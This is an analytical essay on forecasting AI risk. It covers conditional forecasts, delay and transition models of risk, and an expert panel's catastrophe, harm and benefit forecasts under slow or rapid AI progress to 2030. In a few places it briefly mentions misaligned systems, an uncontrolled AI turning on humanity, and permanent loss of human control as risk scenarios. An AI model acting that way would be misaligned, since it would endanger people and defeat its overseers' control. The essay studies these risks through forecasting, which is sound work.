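# Forecast horizons and AI: what progress to 2030 says about outcomes later in the century

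## Forecast horizons and what a 2030 window could tell us about later decades

A forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. In 2026, a forecast about 2030 has a horizon of four years and a forecast about 2100 has a horizon of seventy-four. Official work on the future of AI tends to use short horizons. The OECD's scenarios, which appear in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe four broad ways AI could stand in 2030, beginning with one in which progress stalls. The scenarios in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) go as far as a "take-off" in which misaligned systems, whose aims differ from the ones their makers intended, pose severe risks. Both sets end in 2030, but the outcomes people argue about most (a catastrophe, a permanent loss of human control, lasting prosperity) may come decades later.

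A forecast horizon also differs from the task time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which measures AI capability by how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a system completes at a stated success rate.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance in forecasting. Questions about the next few years resolve quickly, but their bearing on long-run risk is debatable, while questions about the long run are plainly relevant but may take decades to resolve. We can check a forecast about 2030 in January 2031, but nobody making AI policy now can wait to check one about 2100. Policymakers therefore often use the forecast about 2030 to judge the one about 2100, and they tend not to examine the link between the two.

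The same problem affects the choice of forecaster. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey project, polls them alongside AI experts and the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Superforecasters' record comes mostly from short-range questions because, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, scientists and gamblers do not want to wait fifty years for a result or a payoff. Superforecasters therefore have a track record to support their forecasts for 2030, but mostly lack one for 2100.

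### How conditional forecasts add up

A forecast of catastrophe "by 2100" is a cumulative probability, the chance that the event has happened at any time up to that date. It cannot fall as the date moves out, because anything that has happened by 2050 has also happened by 2100. Underneath it is a hazard rate: the chance per year that the event occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. With a constant hazard of h per year, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h)^n, and the cumulative probability is one minus that. A hazard of 0.2% a year comes to 2.0% after ten years and 18.1% after a hundred. (The second figure falls short of 20% because later years only count in the worlds that reach them.)

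A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that some other event or scenario has occurred. If C is a catastrophe by 2100 and S is one possible state of AI in 2030, then P(C|S) is the chance of the catastrophe in worlds where S comes true. The law of total probability ties these numbers to the overall forecast:

$$P(C) = \sum_{S} P(S)\,P(C \mid S)$$

If exactly one of a list of scenarios must happen, the total probability of catastrophe is the sum of each scenario's probability multiplied by the chance of catastrophe within it.

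Karger and colleagues sketch a probability tree that applies this calculation over a shorter period. It starts with a question about 2030, whether AI scores above 70% on a set of programming problems called APPS, and gives this a 50% chance. If AI does, there is a 45% chance that annual global growth exceeds 15% by 2045. The chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 is then 20% with such growth and 8% without it. If AI doesn't pass 70%, the chance of such growth drops to 10%, and the chances of catastrophe drop to 5% with it and 1% without it. The total chance of catastrophe is therefore 13.4% if AI passes 70% and 1.4% if it doesn't. Since the two results are equally likely, the forecast before the test result is known should be their average, 7.4%.

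A forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A scenario can therefore raise the long-run estimate sharply only if it is unlikely, or if its failure to occur would lower the estimate by a comparable amount. For example, if fast progress to 2030 would triple a forecaster's estimate for 2100, slow progress must lower it.

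Karger and colleagues set a second tree beside the first, and it opens with the question of whether the Boston Red Sox win the 2030 World Series. The later branches are the same whether or not they win, so the answer is no help in forecasting 2070. Real questions about AI in 2030 fall somewhere between the two trees, possibly closer to the second, since *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* puts the value of one of the best questions its participants found at about 5% of their disagreement over 2100.

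The weights P(S) need as much care as the conditional probabilities. Scenarios written in prose rarely cover every possibility, and the real 2030 will not match any of them in every detail. A reader commenting under *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the survey behind a reported 28% chance of slow progress had asked how likely the slow scenario was to be the best match for reality, which is a looser condition than coming true as written. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, agreed to correct the wording. Using a "best match" percentage in the formula is reasonable only if the people who supplied P(C|S) were also picturing the whole range of worlds for which that scenario is the best match.

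### What 2030 causes and what it reveals

If the APPS tree is right and AI achieves the strong score in 2030, the estimate for 2070 rises from 7.4% to 13.4%. It could rise for two quite different reasons.

A high score on a programming test by 2030 could change forecasts for later decades in two ways. The link could be causal, since capable programming systems could speed up later AI research, upset labour markets and leave governments less time to react, making the decades after 2030 more dangerous. It could also be evidential. The score might change nothing but show that powerful AI was easier to build than people had thought, which would have been true whether or not anybody ran the test. A conditional forecast combines both effects without showing how much each contributes.

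*Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) gives an example with real numbers. A prediction market, where people bet on future events and prices act as probabilities, put the chance of a nuclear launch in combat in 2022 at 6% and the chance of NATO declaring a no-fly zone in Ukraine at 5%. Conditional on a no-fly zone, the chance of a launch was 18%. By the law of total probability, 0.06 = 0.05 × 0.18 + 0.95 × p, where p is the chance of a launch without a no-fly zone, so p is about 5.4%. A launch was thus 3.3 times as likely with a no-fly zone as without. These prices are consistent with the natural explanation, that NATO and Russian aircraft would clash and the fighting would escalate, but also with a no-fly zone that did no harm itself and only revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive people who would go on to send tanks.

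A catastrophe in 2080 cannot cause fast AI progress in 2029, but a hidden common cause could lead to both. Dynomight gives the example of a chief executive whose dismissal precedes a fall in the share price. A hostile new owner may have planned both the dismissal and the ruin of the company. For AI, an obvious candidate is a bitter race between states or companies, which could produce rapid progress by 2030 and, separately, careless deployment in the 2040s. Measures that slowed progress without ending the race would then improve safety less than one would infer from the conditional estimates.

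The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) claims only that forecasts under different scenarios "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid near-term progress. LEAP respondents gave mostly causal reasons (faster progress leaves society and policy less time to adapt), but the question also allowed them to factor in anything else they would infer about a world with rapid progress.

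A forecast for 2100 that is conditional on rapid AI progress to 2030 reflects both the effects of that progress and what the progress is evidence of. Someone in January 2031 who has watched rapid progress and wants to know how worried to be about 2100 can use the whole forecast. A government deciding in 2026 whether to slow AI down needs to isolate the effects, which the conditional forecast could overstate or understate.

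It is hard to separate what an event causes from what it only indicates. Randomisation would do it, because an event decided by coin toss tells us nothing about the conditions that preceded it, but nobody is going to randomise the pace of AI development. Astral Codex Ten reports another idea from researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute. They suggest asking for forecasts under every combination of the background conditions that might matter, then comparing branches that differ only in the condition of interest. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 branches, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI forecaster at a higher cost. Nobody has yet published a study of how well this works. The institute's researchers are testing AI systems' causal forecasts on Freeciv, a strategy game in which one can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows.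 Dynomight is sceptical of the general approach, arguing that one must control for everything that influences both events and nothing that either event influences, which is usually difficult and sometimes impossible.

For questions about a policy, Karger and colleagues instead ask forecasters to imagine the policy taking effect immediately, with all else unchanged. This removes the common causes by assumption. However, the resulting forecasts cannot be scored against future events, and the ability to score forecasts was what made short horizons attractive.

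### The delay model and the transition model

Even the purely causal link can take different forms, and its form determines whether two worlds that differ in 2030 still differ in 2100. The models below are illustrations, and I chose their numbers to make the arithmetic easy, not as estimates.

In the delay model, dangerous AI arrives in 2030 in a rapid world and in 2045 in a slow one. Once it arrives, each world faces the same hazard of 0.2% a year. By 2050, the cumulative risk is about 3.9% in the rapid world, after twenty years of exposure, and about 1.0% in the slow world, after five. By 2100, after seventy and fifty-five years of exposure, the risks are 13.1% and 10.4%. The ratio between the two risks falls from about 4 in 2050 to 1.25 in 2100 because the fifteen-year difference in arrival is a much smaller share of the time to 2100 than of the time to 2050.

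In the transition model, a world faces risk only once, while it passes from having no such AI to having it. The risk is 10% if people rush the transition and 2% if they do not. Neither figure changes after the transition, so the ratio between them is still 5 in 2100 or 2300. What happens around 2030 would therefore matter for the whole century, and a forecaster who knew only whether the transition was rushed would know most of what could be known about the risk.

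The two models draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk as one that grows with the time spent in a condition, such as the risk of an asteroid strike. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition and does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The entry describes AI as perhaps the clearest step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also classes AI as a step risk, on the grounds that a superintelligent AI would soon either cause a catastrophe or be able to prevent all others.

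The delay model has a feature that should make one wary of it. Its hazard never ends, so catastrophe is certain eventually in both worlds and the date of arrival makes no difference to the final outcome. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, treat this as one of only two possibilities when risk depends on the level of technology alone. They write the chance of surviving to date t as

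$$S_t = e^{-\int_0^t \delta_s\,ds}$$

where δ is the hazard rate. If the area under the hazard curve is infinite, survival has probability zero at any speed. If the area is finite, because later technology eventually makes the world safe, then moving faster along the same path shrinks the area, since civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level.

A small change to the delay model shows why it is hard to infer risk by 2100 from progress to 2030: the world with higher near-term risk can be the safer one over the century. In this version, the danger lasts thirty years in the slow world, from 2045 to 2075, but only fifteen in the rapid one, from 2030 to 2045, because protective technology also arrives sooner. By 2050 the cumulative risk is 3.0% in the rapid world and 1.0% in the slow one. By 2100 it is still 3.0% in the rapid world but has risen to 5.8% in the slow one.

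Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result holds only if everything that determines the hazard accelerates together. In their counterexample, danger grows with technology, while safeguards improve over time regardless of technology. Speeding up technology alone can then turn a finite total risk into an infinite one. The LEAP respondents who wrote about lost time to adapt had, in effect, the same worry. The abstract of the paper's newer version, in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), describes a risk-minimising growth rate that is "typically positive" and possibly high, which leaves open the possibility of growing too fast.

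The transition model also makes a strong implicit assumption that rushing makes the step more dangerous. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 slides, the hazard is proportional to the speed of technological change raised to a power, ζ. When ζ equals 1, speed has no direct effect on total risk, because a world that moves twice as fast faces double the hazard for half the time. A ratio of 5 requires ζ above 1. With ζ equal to 2, for instance, a transition made five times as fast carries five times the cumulative hazard, roughly the gap between 2% and 10%.

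Haste could also do damage by leaving less time to learn how to build AI safely. How much this matters depends on how fast people learn, and guesses about that differ widely. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* starts from a 50% chance of catastrophe and assumes that each year of alignment research lowers it by about one percentage point. Fifteen more years would therefore bring it to 35%, a ratio of only about 1.4. In the baseline calibration of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of pauses in AI development, each year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by 0.36. At that rate, about nineteen months of extra research would reduce a 10% step risk to 2%. The first figure is admittedly a guess and the second is a modelling choice, and how persistent the 2030 gap is depends on which is closer to the truth.

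AI development may well carry both sorts of risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes a reference scenario with a 75% chance of a permanent loss of human control. Half of the cumulative hazard comes from time spent at each level of capability and half from gains in capability. Slower development gives safety knowledge more months to grow before each level, but it also adds months of exposure at that level. In this scenario, three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability range, so the cumulative probability of losing control is only about 29% at the midpoint. A record that stops there would badly understate the later risk.

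### Ratios and percentage points

People often say that such forecasts converge or diverge at later dates, which means little unless they name the scale. The table compares the models above with a further illustration, in which the hazard from 2030 onward is 0.4% a year if progress is rapid and 0.1% if it is not.

| Illustration | Rapid and slow by 2050 | Rapid and slow by 2100 | Ratio, 2050 to 2100 | Gap in points, 2050 to 2100 |
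|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, danger never ends | 3.9%, 1.0% | 13.1%, 10.4% | 3.9 to 1.25 | 2.9 to 2.6 |
| Delay, rapid world gets through sooner | 3.0%, 1.0% | 3.0%, 5.8% | 3.0 to 0.5 | 2.0 to −2.9 |
| Transition, risk taken once | 10%, 2% | 10%, 2% | 5 to 5 | 8 to 8 |
| Lasting difference in hazard | 7.7%, 2.0% | 24.5%, 6.8% | 3.9 to 3.6 | 5.7 to 17.7 |

In the last row, the ratio shrinks a little while the gap in percentage points triples, so someone could report either mild convergence or sharp divergence from the same four numbers, depending on which measure they used. In the delay model, the ratio falls sharply but the gap hardly changes, because the fifteen-year head start is worth about three points at any date. The two worlds' chances of survival do not converge at all in that model. From 2045 onward, the rapid world's chance of having survived is always about 97% of the slow world's.

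By 2050, the ratio is between 3 and 5 in all four rows. Nobody could tell the models apart from forecasts that stopped there, although their results for 2100 differ even on which world is safer. Identifying the mechanism requires long-range forecasts of how the ratio changes between two later dates, and nobody can yet check such forecasts.

For decisions, the gap in percentage points usually matters more than the ratio. Karger and colleagues recommend judging policies by absolute rather than relative reductions in risk, since halving a threat of 1 in 1,000 does more good than halving one of 1 in 100,000. A tenfold ratio between two tiny probabilities for 2030 may represent far fewer expected deaths than a ratio of 1.25 for 2100. In LEAP's median expert forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe, the rapid-to-slow ratio falls from about 12 for 2030 to 5 for 2100, while the gap widens from under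 one percentage point to eight.

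## The 2026 expert panel on catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress

Those medians come from the ninth wave of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The institute asked how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe, which it defines as more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people today) dying within five years. Panelists gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100 twice, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress.

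### The panel and the scenarios

LEAP began in June 2025 and is due to run through 2028. It started with about 340 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. About a quarter of the industry group worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Panelists answer a new set of questions roughly once a month and explain their reasoning in writing. Most questions are precise enough for the institute to score the answers later.

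The experts on this panel disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in expert forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Profession explains little of the disagreement. In the first three waves, only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups of experts showed a statistically significant difference, about what chance would produce. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that expert surveys are prone to framing effects, selection bias and anchoring. Questioning the same people repeatedly, as this panel does, may help separate real changes of mind from noise, but that takes several waves and does little to improve a single estimate of catastrophe risk.

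The institute's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it to do those things. A capability counts only if AI can do the task about as reliably as human professionals did in 2025, at a cost no higher than their pay.

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student but rarely finds new solutions to hard problems, so scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced human eight hours. It can make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, but its novels need heavy rewriting. Some household robots can unload a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help.

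In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The moderate scenario lies between the slow and rapid ones, so comparing those two covers almost the whole range that the institute gave its panelists.

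### Catastrophe forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100

The table gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related global catastrophe. The middle row, for which panelists assumed no scenario, comes from a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr republished in Greek in September 2026.

| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
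| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rapid minus slow, in points | 0.92 | 4 | 8 |

The ratio of the forecast risk of catastrophe under rapid progress to that under slow progress falls between 2030 and 2050, then stops falling. The gap in percentage points grows throughout and doubles between 2050 and 2100. Learning in 2030 that progress had been rapid would raise the median expert's estimate for 2100 by five percentage points, and learning that it had been slow would lower it by three.

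Superforecasters give lower probabilities than experts, with medians of 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100 when no scenario is specified. The experts' median is three times as high for 2030 and about twice as high for 2100, though the gap grows from 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points. According to Insider.gr, both groups roughly doubled their estimates when asked to assume rapid progress. The experts' median did roughly double for 2100, but it more than tripled for 2030. If the superforecasters' median for 2100 also doubled, it would be near 5%, about the same as the experts' median without a scenario.

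The institute's published highlights of the wave do not include catastrophe medians for the moderate scenario, or superforecasters' medians under each scenario.

### Testing the delay and transition models

These medians allow a rough test of the delay model, in which slow progress only postpones the danger, and the transition model, in which each world takes its risk once. The test depends mostly on what happens after 2050. If a slow world gets to 2050 without a catastrophe, its risk over the next fifty years is about 1.0%. For a rapid world the figure is 5.3%. Spreading each period's risk evenly over its years gives these annual hazards:

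| Period | Slow | Rapid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.02% | 0.22% | 12.6 |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% | 0.21% | 4.5 |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% | 0.11% | 5.3 |

Under the delay model, the two hazards in the last row should be equal, because dangerous AI would have reached both worlds by then. But the rapid world's hazard is still five times the slow world's.

The length of the delay leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the danger starts in 2030 in the rapid world and risk grows in proportion to years of exposure. By 2050 the rapid world has had 20 years of exposure, so a ratio of 5 means the slow world has had 4, a delay of 16 years. By 2100 the rapid world has had 70 years, so the slow world must have had 14, a delay of 56 years. No single delay gives both ratios. With a 16-year delay, the slow world's risk by 2100 would be nearly 8%, but the median expert gave 2%.

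Delay alone does not fit the panel's forecasts, even if the danger fades over time, as it does in the rapid world, where the annual hazard halves after 2050. The slow world reaches 1% in 2050 and the rapid world reaches it in 2030, so the slow world would follow the same path twenty years behind. By 2100 it would be where the rapid world was in 2080, which is again around 8%.

The transition model fits the ratio better, since it correctly predicts that the ratio holds steady at 5. However, it also implies that risk stops growing once the transition is over, and in both worlds the risk doubles between 2050 and 2100. Uncertainty about timing could explain the doubling, since the transition might come after 2050. But the transition should then come later in the slow world and push more of that world's risk into the second half of the century, whereas the medians put exactly half of the century's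 risk before 2050 in both worlds.

A lasting difference in hazard fits the medians best, with the annual risk of catastrophe about five times as high in the rapid world from the 2030s to the 2090s. Rapid early progress might cause this difference by doing lasting damage, for example by leaving institutions permanently behind the technology. Alternatively, slow progress to 2030 might be a sign that very powerful AI is far off or will not arrive this century, in which case many of the slow worlds would never face the danger. The medians are compatible with either explanation, but only the first would give a government reason to slow AI down.

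Rounding does not change this result much. People tend to give round answers such as 1%, 5% or 10%, but if the true slow-world median for 2100 were anywhere from 1.5% to 2.5%, the ratio would be between 4 and 6.7, still far above the 1.3 expected from a 16-year delay.

A more serious problem is that a ratio of medians may not match any panelist's view. Suppose three panelists give 1%, 10% and 30% for 2100 if progress is rapid, and 1%, 2% and 25% if it is slow. The medians are 10% and 2%, a ratio of 5, although two of the three panelists think the early pace hardly matters. The real panel could include many people who think slow progress only delays catastrophe and others who think it makes a permanent difference. Finding out would require the median of the panelists' individual ratios, which the published highlights do not include.

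Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026). They argue that these probabilities do not come from a validated model or method and that policymakers should not treat them like other quantitative forecasts. Narayanan advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable, so the objection is specific to existential risk. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity need not be existential, but forecasting it raises the same difficulty, because no comparable AI disaster has occurred from which to estimate a rate. The panel's figures are better evidence of how informed people relate AI progress by 2030 to the risk in 2100 than of how large that risk will be.

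### The panelists' reasons

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises risk by leaving less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into imposing protections. If they are right, the annual hazard should eventually fall. The panel did forecast a decline after 2050 in both scenarios, though panelists may have had other reasons for that.

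Insider.gr lists routes to catastrophe from the panel, including engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, a nuclear conflict that AI escalates and an uncontrolled AI that turns on humanity. One of the less worried forecasters thought that so many deaths would most plausibly result from human decisions, even if AI played a supporting part.

None of these reasons explains why a condition set in 2030 should still matter in 2100. Having too little time to adapt is clearly a problem in the 2030s, but by the 2080s people would have had decades to adapt under either slow or rapid progress. The institute's highlights also don't explain why some panelists gave similar figures under every scenario, and the institute refers readers to the LEAP website for the fuller analysis of rationales. That omission could matter, since Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*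 that the full report on LEAP's fifth wave told "a very different story" from the institute's short post about it. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters' reputation, which was the subject of that dispute, but its warning about relying on short posts applies here too.

The institute also asked about a catastrophe from any cause, and this time it calculated AI's share of the risk for each expert. The median expert attributes 67% of the century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. With rapid progress, the median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is 15% from any cause and 10% from AI, which leaves about five percentage points for other causes. With slow progress, the risk from AI is 2%. If that is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%, which again leaves about five points. By this rough arithmetic, experts think the pace of AI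 progress changes the risk from AI but has little effect on other risks.

Panelists disagreed about whether AI and non-AI risks can be separated. Those who attributed a large share of the total risk to AI argued that it is becoming so entangled with every path to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. Those who attributed a small share to AI regarded the main non-AI dangers as substantial in their own right. If a faulty AI warning system started a nuclear war in 2070, some panelists would probably count it as an AI catastrophe and others as a non-AI one.

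### The dispute over the scenario question

The scenarios date from the first LEAP survey, in 2025, when the institute asked panelists which of the three would best match the world at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the EA Forum, objected that even the slowest option assumed a lot of progress. Its author wanted the lowest option to be one in which AI more or less stagnates, and feared that leaving it out would anchor people on faster progress. As evidence, the author cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median date for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, whereas the slow scenario has robots unloading dishwashers by the end of 2030.

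One of the LEAP report's authors replied that the three options cover everything, because a world slower than the slow scenario still matches that scenario best. The institute had also wanted to keep the survey short, and it used other questions to cover the extremes. Some panelists had complained instead that the slow scenario was too slow, because AI had already reached it. The reply addresses the logic of the question but not anchoring, which researchers can measure only by giving different people different versions. The LEAP author said that the panel includes such tests and that the institute would publish more about them.

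The same issue affects what "slow" means in Wave 9. A panelist who pictured the slow scenario as written would imagine fairly useful AI that is still improving in 2030. A panelist who pictured every future that fits the slow scenario better than the other scenarios would include worlds where AI stalled in 2027, and would probably give a lower figure for 2100. The fivefold ratio may partly reflect how many panelists read the scenario the second way.

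The post also objected to the institute's report that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, so the answers were forecasts of vote shares. The critic compared them to an election model that expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, which does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

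The share of the panel that a forecaster expects to choose "rapid" can differ a good deal from the probability they give rapid progress. For example, a forecaster might give rapid progress a 10% chance, and expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it does not. Their best guess for the vote share would then be 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or 21.5%, more than double their probability of rapid progress.

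The institute first agreed to add the words "best matching" but defended presenting the results as probabilities. It later accepted the objection and rewrote the passage to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The institute asked the question this way because in 2030 it can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. But the question took up more than three pages. At least one superforecaster later said he had answered as if it asked for a probability, and nobody knows how many others did the same.

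The correction does not change the Wave 9 table, because those panelists were told to assume a scenario and did not have to say how likely it was. It does affect any attempt to combine the scenarios. If the 23% were treated as the probability of rapid progress anyway, the rapid scenario would account for 0.23 of the 0.3 percentage points of risk by 2030, or about three quarters, but only 2.3 of the 5 points by 2100. More than half of the risk by 2100 would then come from scenarios in which progress to 2030 was not rapid. If the probability of rapid progress were 15%, the rapid scenario's share of the risk by 2100 would fall to 30%. Most of the risk could therefore remain even if progress to 2030 were not rapid, but the panel's answers are too ambiguous to show how much.

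### Smaller harms, cybercrime and governments

Respondents in Wave 9 also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. For experts, this implies an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be an AI error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, followed by military systems, then transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

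Superforecasters give this smaller event a higher probability than experts do, but they give a global catastrophe by 2050 less than half the probability that experts do. They expect AI to do serious harm but doubt that the harm will reach that scale.

This makes it harder to infer large risks from small ones, which is one aim of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a newer project that Harford (2026) describes in *The problem with P(doom)*. The project has AI systems forecast AI disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives up to a tenth of humanity, because the smaller ones can be observed and may help in estimating the risk of larger ones. Its forecasts for the largest size are below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, which is compatible with the LEAP medians. The agreement may not be independent evidence, since the AI forecasters could have drawn on the same published estimates.

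The panel's forecasts of cybercrime losses for as early as 2026 depend on how fast AI is assumed to progress by 2030. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses for 2025. If progress is slow, the median expert expects $25 billion for 2026, $35 billion for 2028 and $46 billion for 2031. If it is rapid, the median expert expects $31 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion. The gap between the scenarios grows proportionally as well as in dollars, with the rapid-progress forecast 1.24 times the slow-progress one for 2026 and 1.52 times for 2031.

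In May and June 2026, panelists expected that year's fraud losses to be 24% higher if AI turned out to have progressed rapidly by the end of 2030. AI in 2030 cannot cause fraud in 2026, so panelists must have treated rapid progress by 2030 as a sign that AI was already moving faster in 2026, or that criminals were already making better use of it. If they reasoned this way about a date a few months off, they probably did so about 2100 as well. Some of the fivefold ratio is therefore likely to reflect what rapid progress would indicate about the world, rather than the effects of that speed.

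The experts also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, and without a scenario the median expert expects about the same number in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight turn authoritarian and a 5% chance that at least three do. Experts with higher forecasts argued that rapid progress strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. We can't tell how much of the 25% is due to rapid progress, because the highlights give no matching probability for slow progress or for no scenario. The no-scenario forecast of about two authoritarian countries doesn't fill that gap, since it is compatible with a 5% chance of four and also with a 20% chance.

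An authoritarian turn is the sort of change that could make the speed of early AI progress matter for decades. Protective regulation could work in the other direction. The median expert and the median superforecaster both give a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected a restriction early pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to new EU powers due in August 2026. Those who expected it late thought that companies' voluntary restraint would replace regulation, and that governments tend to regulate the use of a product more than its release. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because both models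 had already been released.

### The MIT study and its lower threshold

*These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (Axios, 2026) reported a panel's estimate of a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. LEAP's median expert gives a much lower chance of a global catastrophe, 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100. If both panels are even roughly right, they must be forecasting different events.

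The higher figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method over three rounds, in which people answer anonymously, see how others reasoned and then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 categories of risk over the next five years. A summary for the EA Forum, *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* (2026), defines a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss or intangible harm on a civilisational scale. Any one of these is enough. LEAP's threshold for a global catastrophe requires more than 800 times as many deaths, and financial loss does not count towards it.

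If current trends continue, the experts put the probability of catastrophe above 10% in 18 of the 24 categories. Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* gives 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for the concentration of power and 16.6% for competition between developers. With cost-effective protective measures, five categories stay above 10%, including environmental damage at 12% and inequality and unemployment at 11%. These two help show how broad the definition of catastrophe is, since a rise in unemployment could easily cost $100 billion without killing anyone. The experts were also unsure how severe the harm would be. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they rated severity from one to five and spread their probability across the middle of the scale as well as the top.

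The categories cannot be added together to get a total. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the study's press release, includes the researchers' warning that the categories overlap and may interact. A single cyberattack might count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competition at once.

LEAP's closest equivalent is its smaller harm event, which has the same $100 billion damage threshold. LEAP's forecast for that event, about 16% by 2031, covers every kind of AI harm and has a threshold of only 50 deaths. The MIT panel gave 21.5% to just one category of harm, with a much higher death threshold, so it seems more worried than LEAP's panel. Part of the difference may come from intangible harms, such as damage to democracy or privacy, which LEAP's question excludes. Most of the roughly seventyfold gap between 21.5% and 0.3%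 comes from the definitions, and the remaining disagreement is small by comparison.

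## Forecasts of growth, health and life satisfaction under the same scenarios

On June 16, 2026, six days after the catastrophe survey closed, LEAP's panelists began forecasting the benefits of AI, again assuming slow or rapid progress to 2030. In the catastrophe forecasts, the gap between the two scenarios keeps growing in percentage points, and the new forecasts help show whether other outcomes follow the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a ten-year gap in life expectancy by 2100, but hardly any gap in life satisfaction.

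### Health, growth and happiness in LEAP's tenth wave

Life expectancy in the US is now about 79 years. The median expert expects it to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. It rose by about 13 years in the 77 years from 1946 to 2023, and the same gain over the 77 years to 2100 would bring it to about 92. The rapid forecast is only three years above that, while the slow one is seven years below it, so most of the gap between the two forecasts comes from low expectations of a world with slow AI progress.

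Some panelists expected the gains to go mainly to people with higher incomes, while optimists thought AI would tackle the main causes of death in ways that most Americans could afford. Others noted that people in Monaco and San Marino already live longer than Americans, and that the US could catch up.

Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters and the public also expect fewer deaths with rapid progress, but the difference between their forecasts for the two scenarios is smaller. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would matter much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep these death rates high. Several thought AI could help by reducing poverty.

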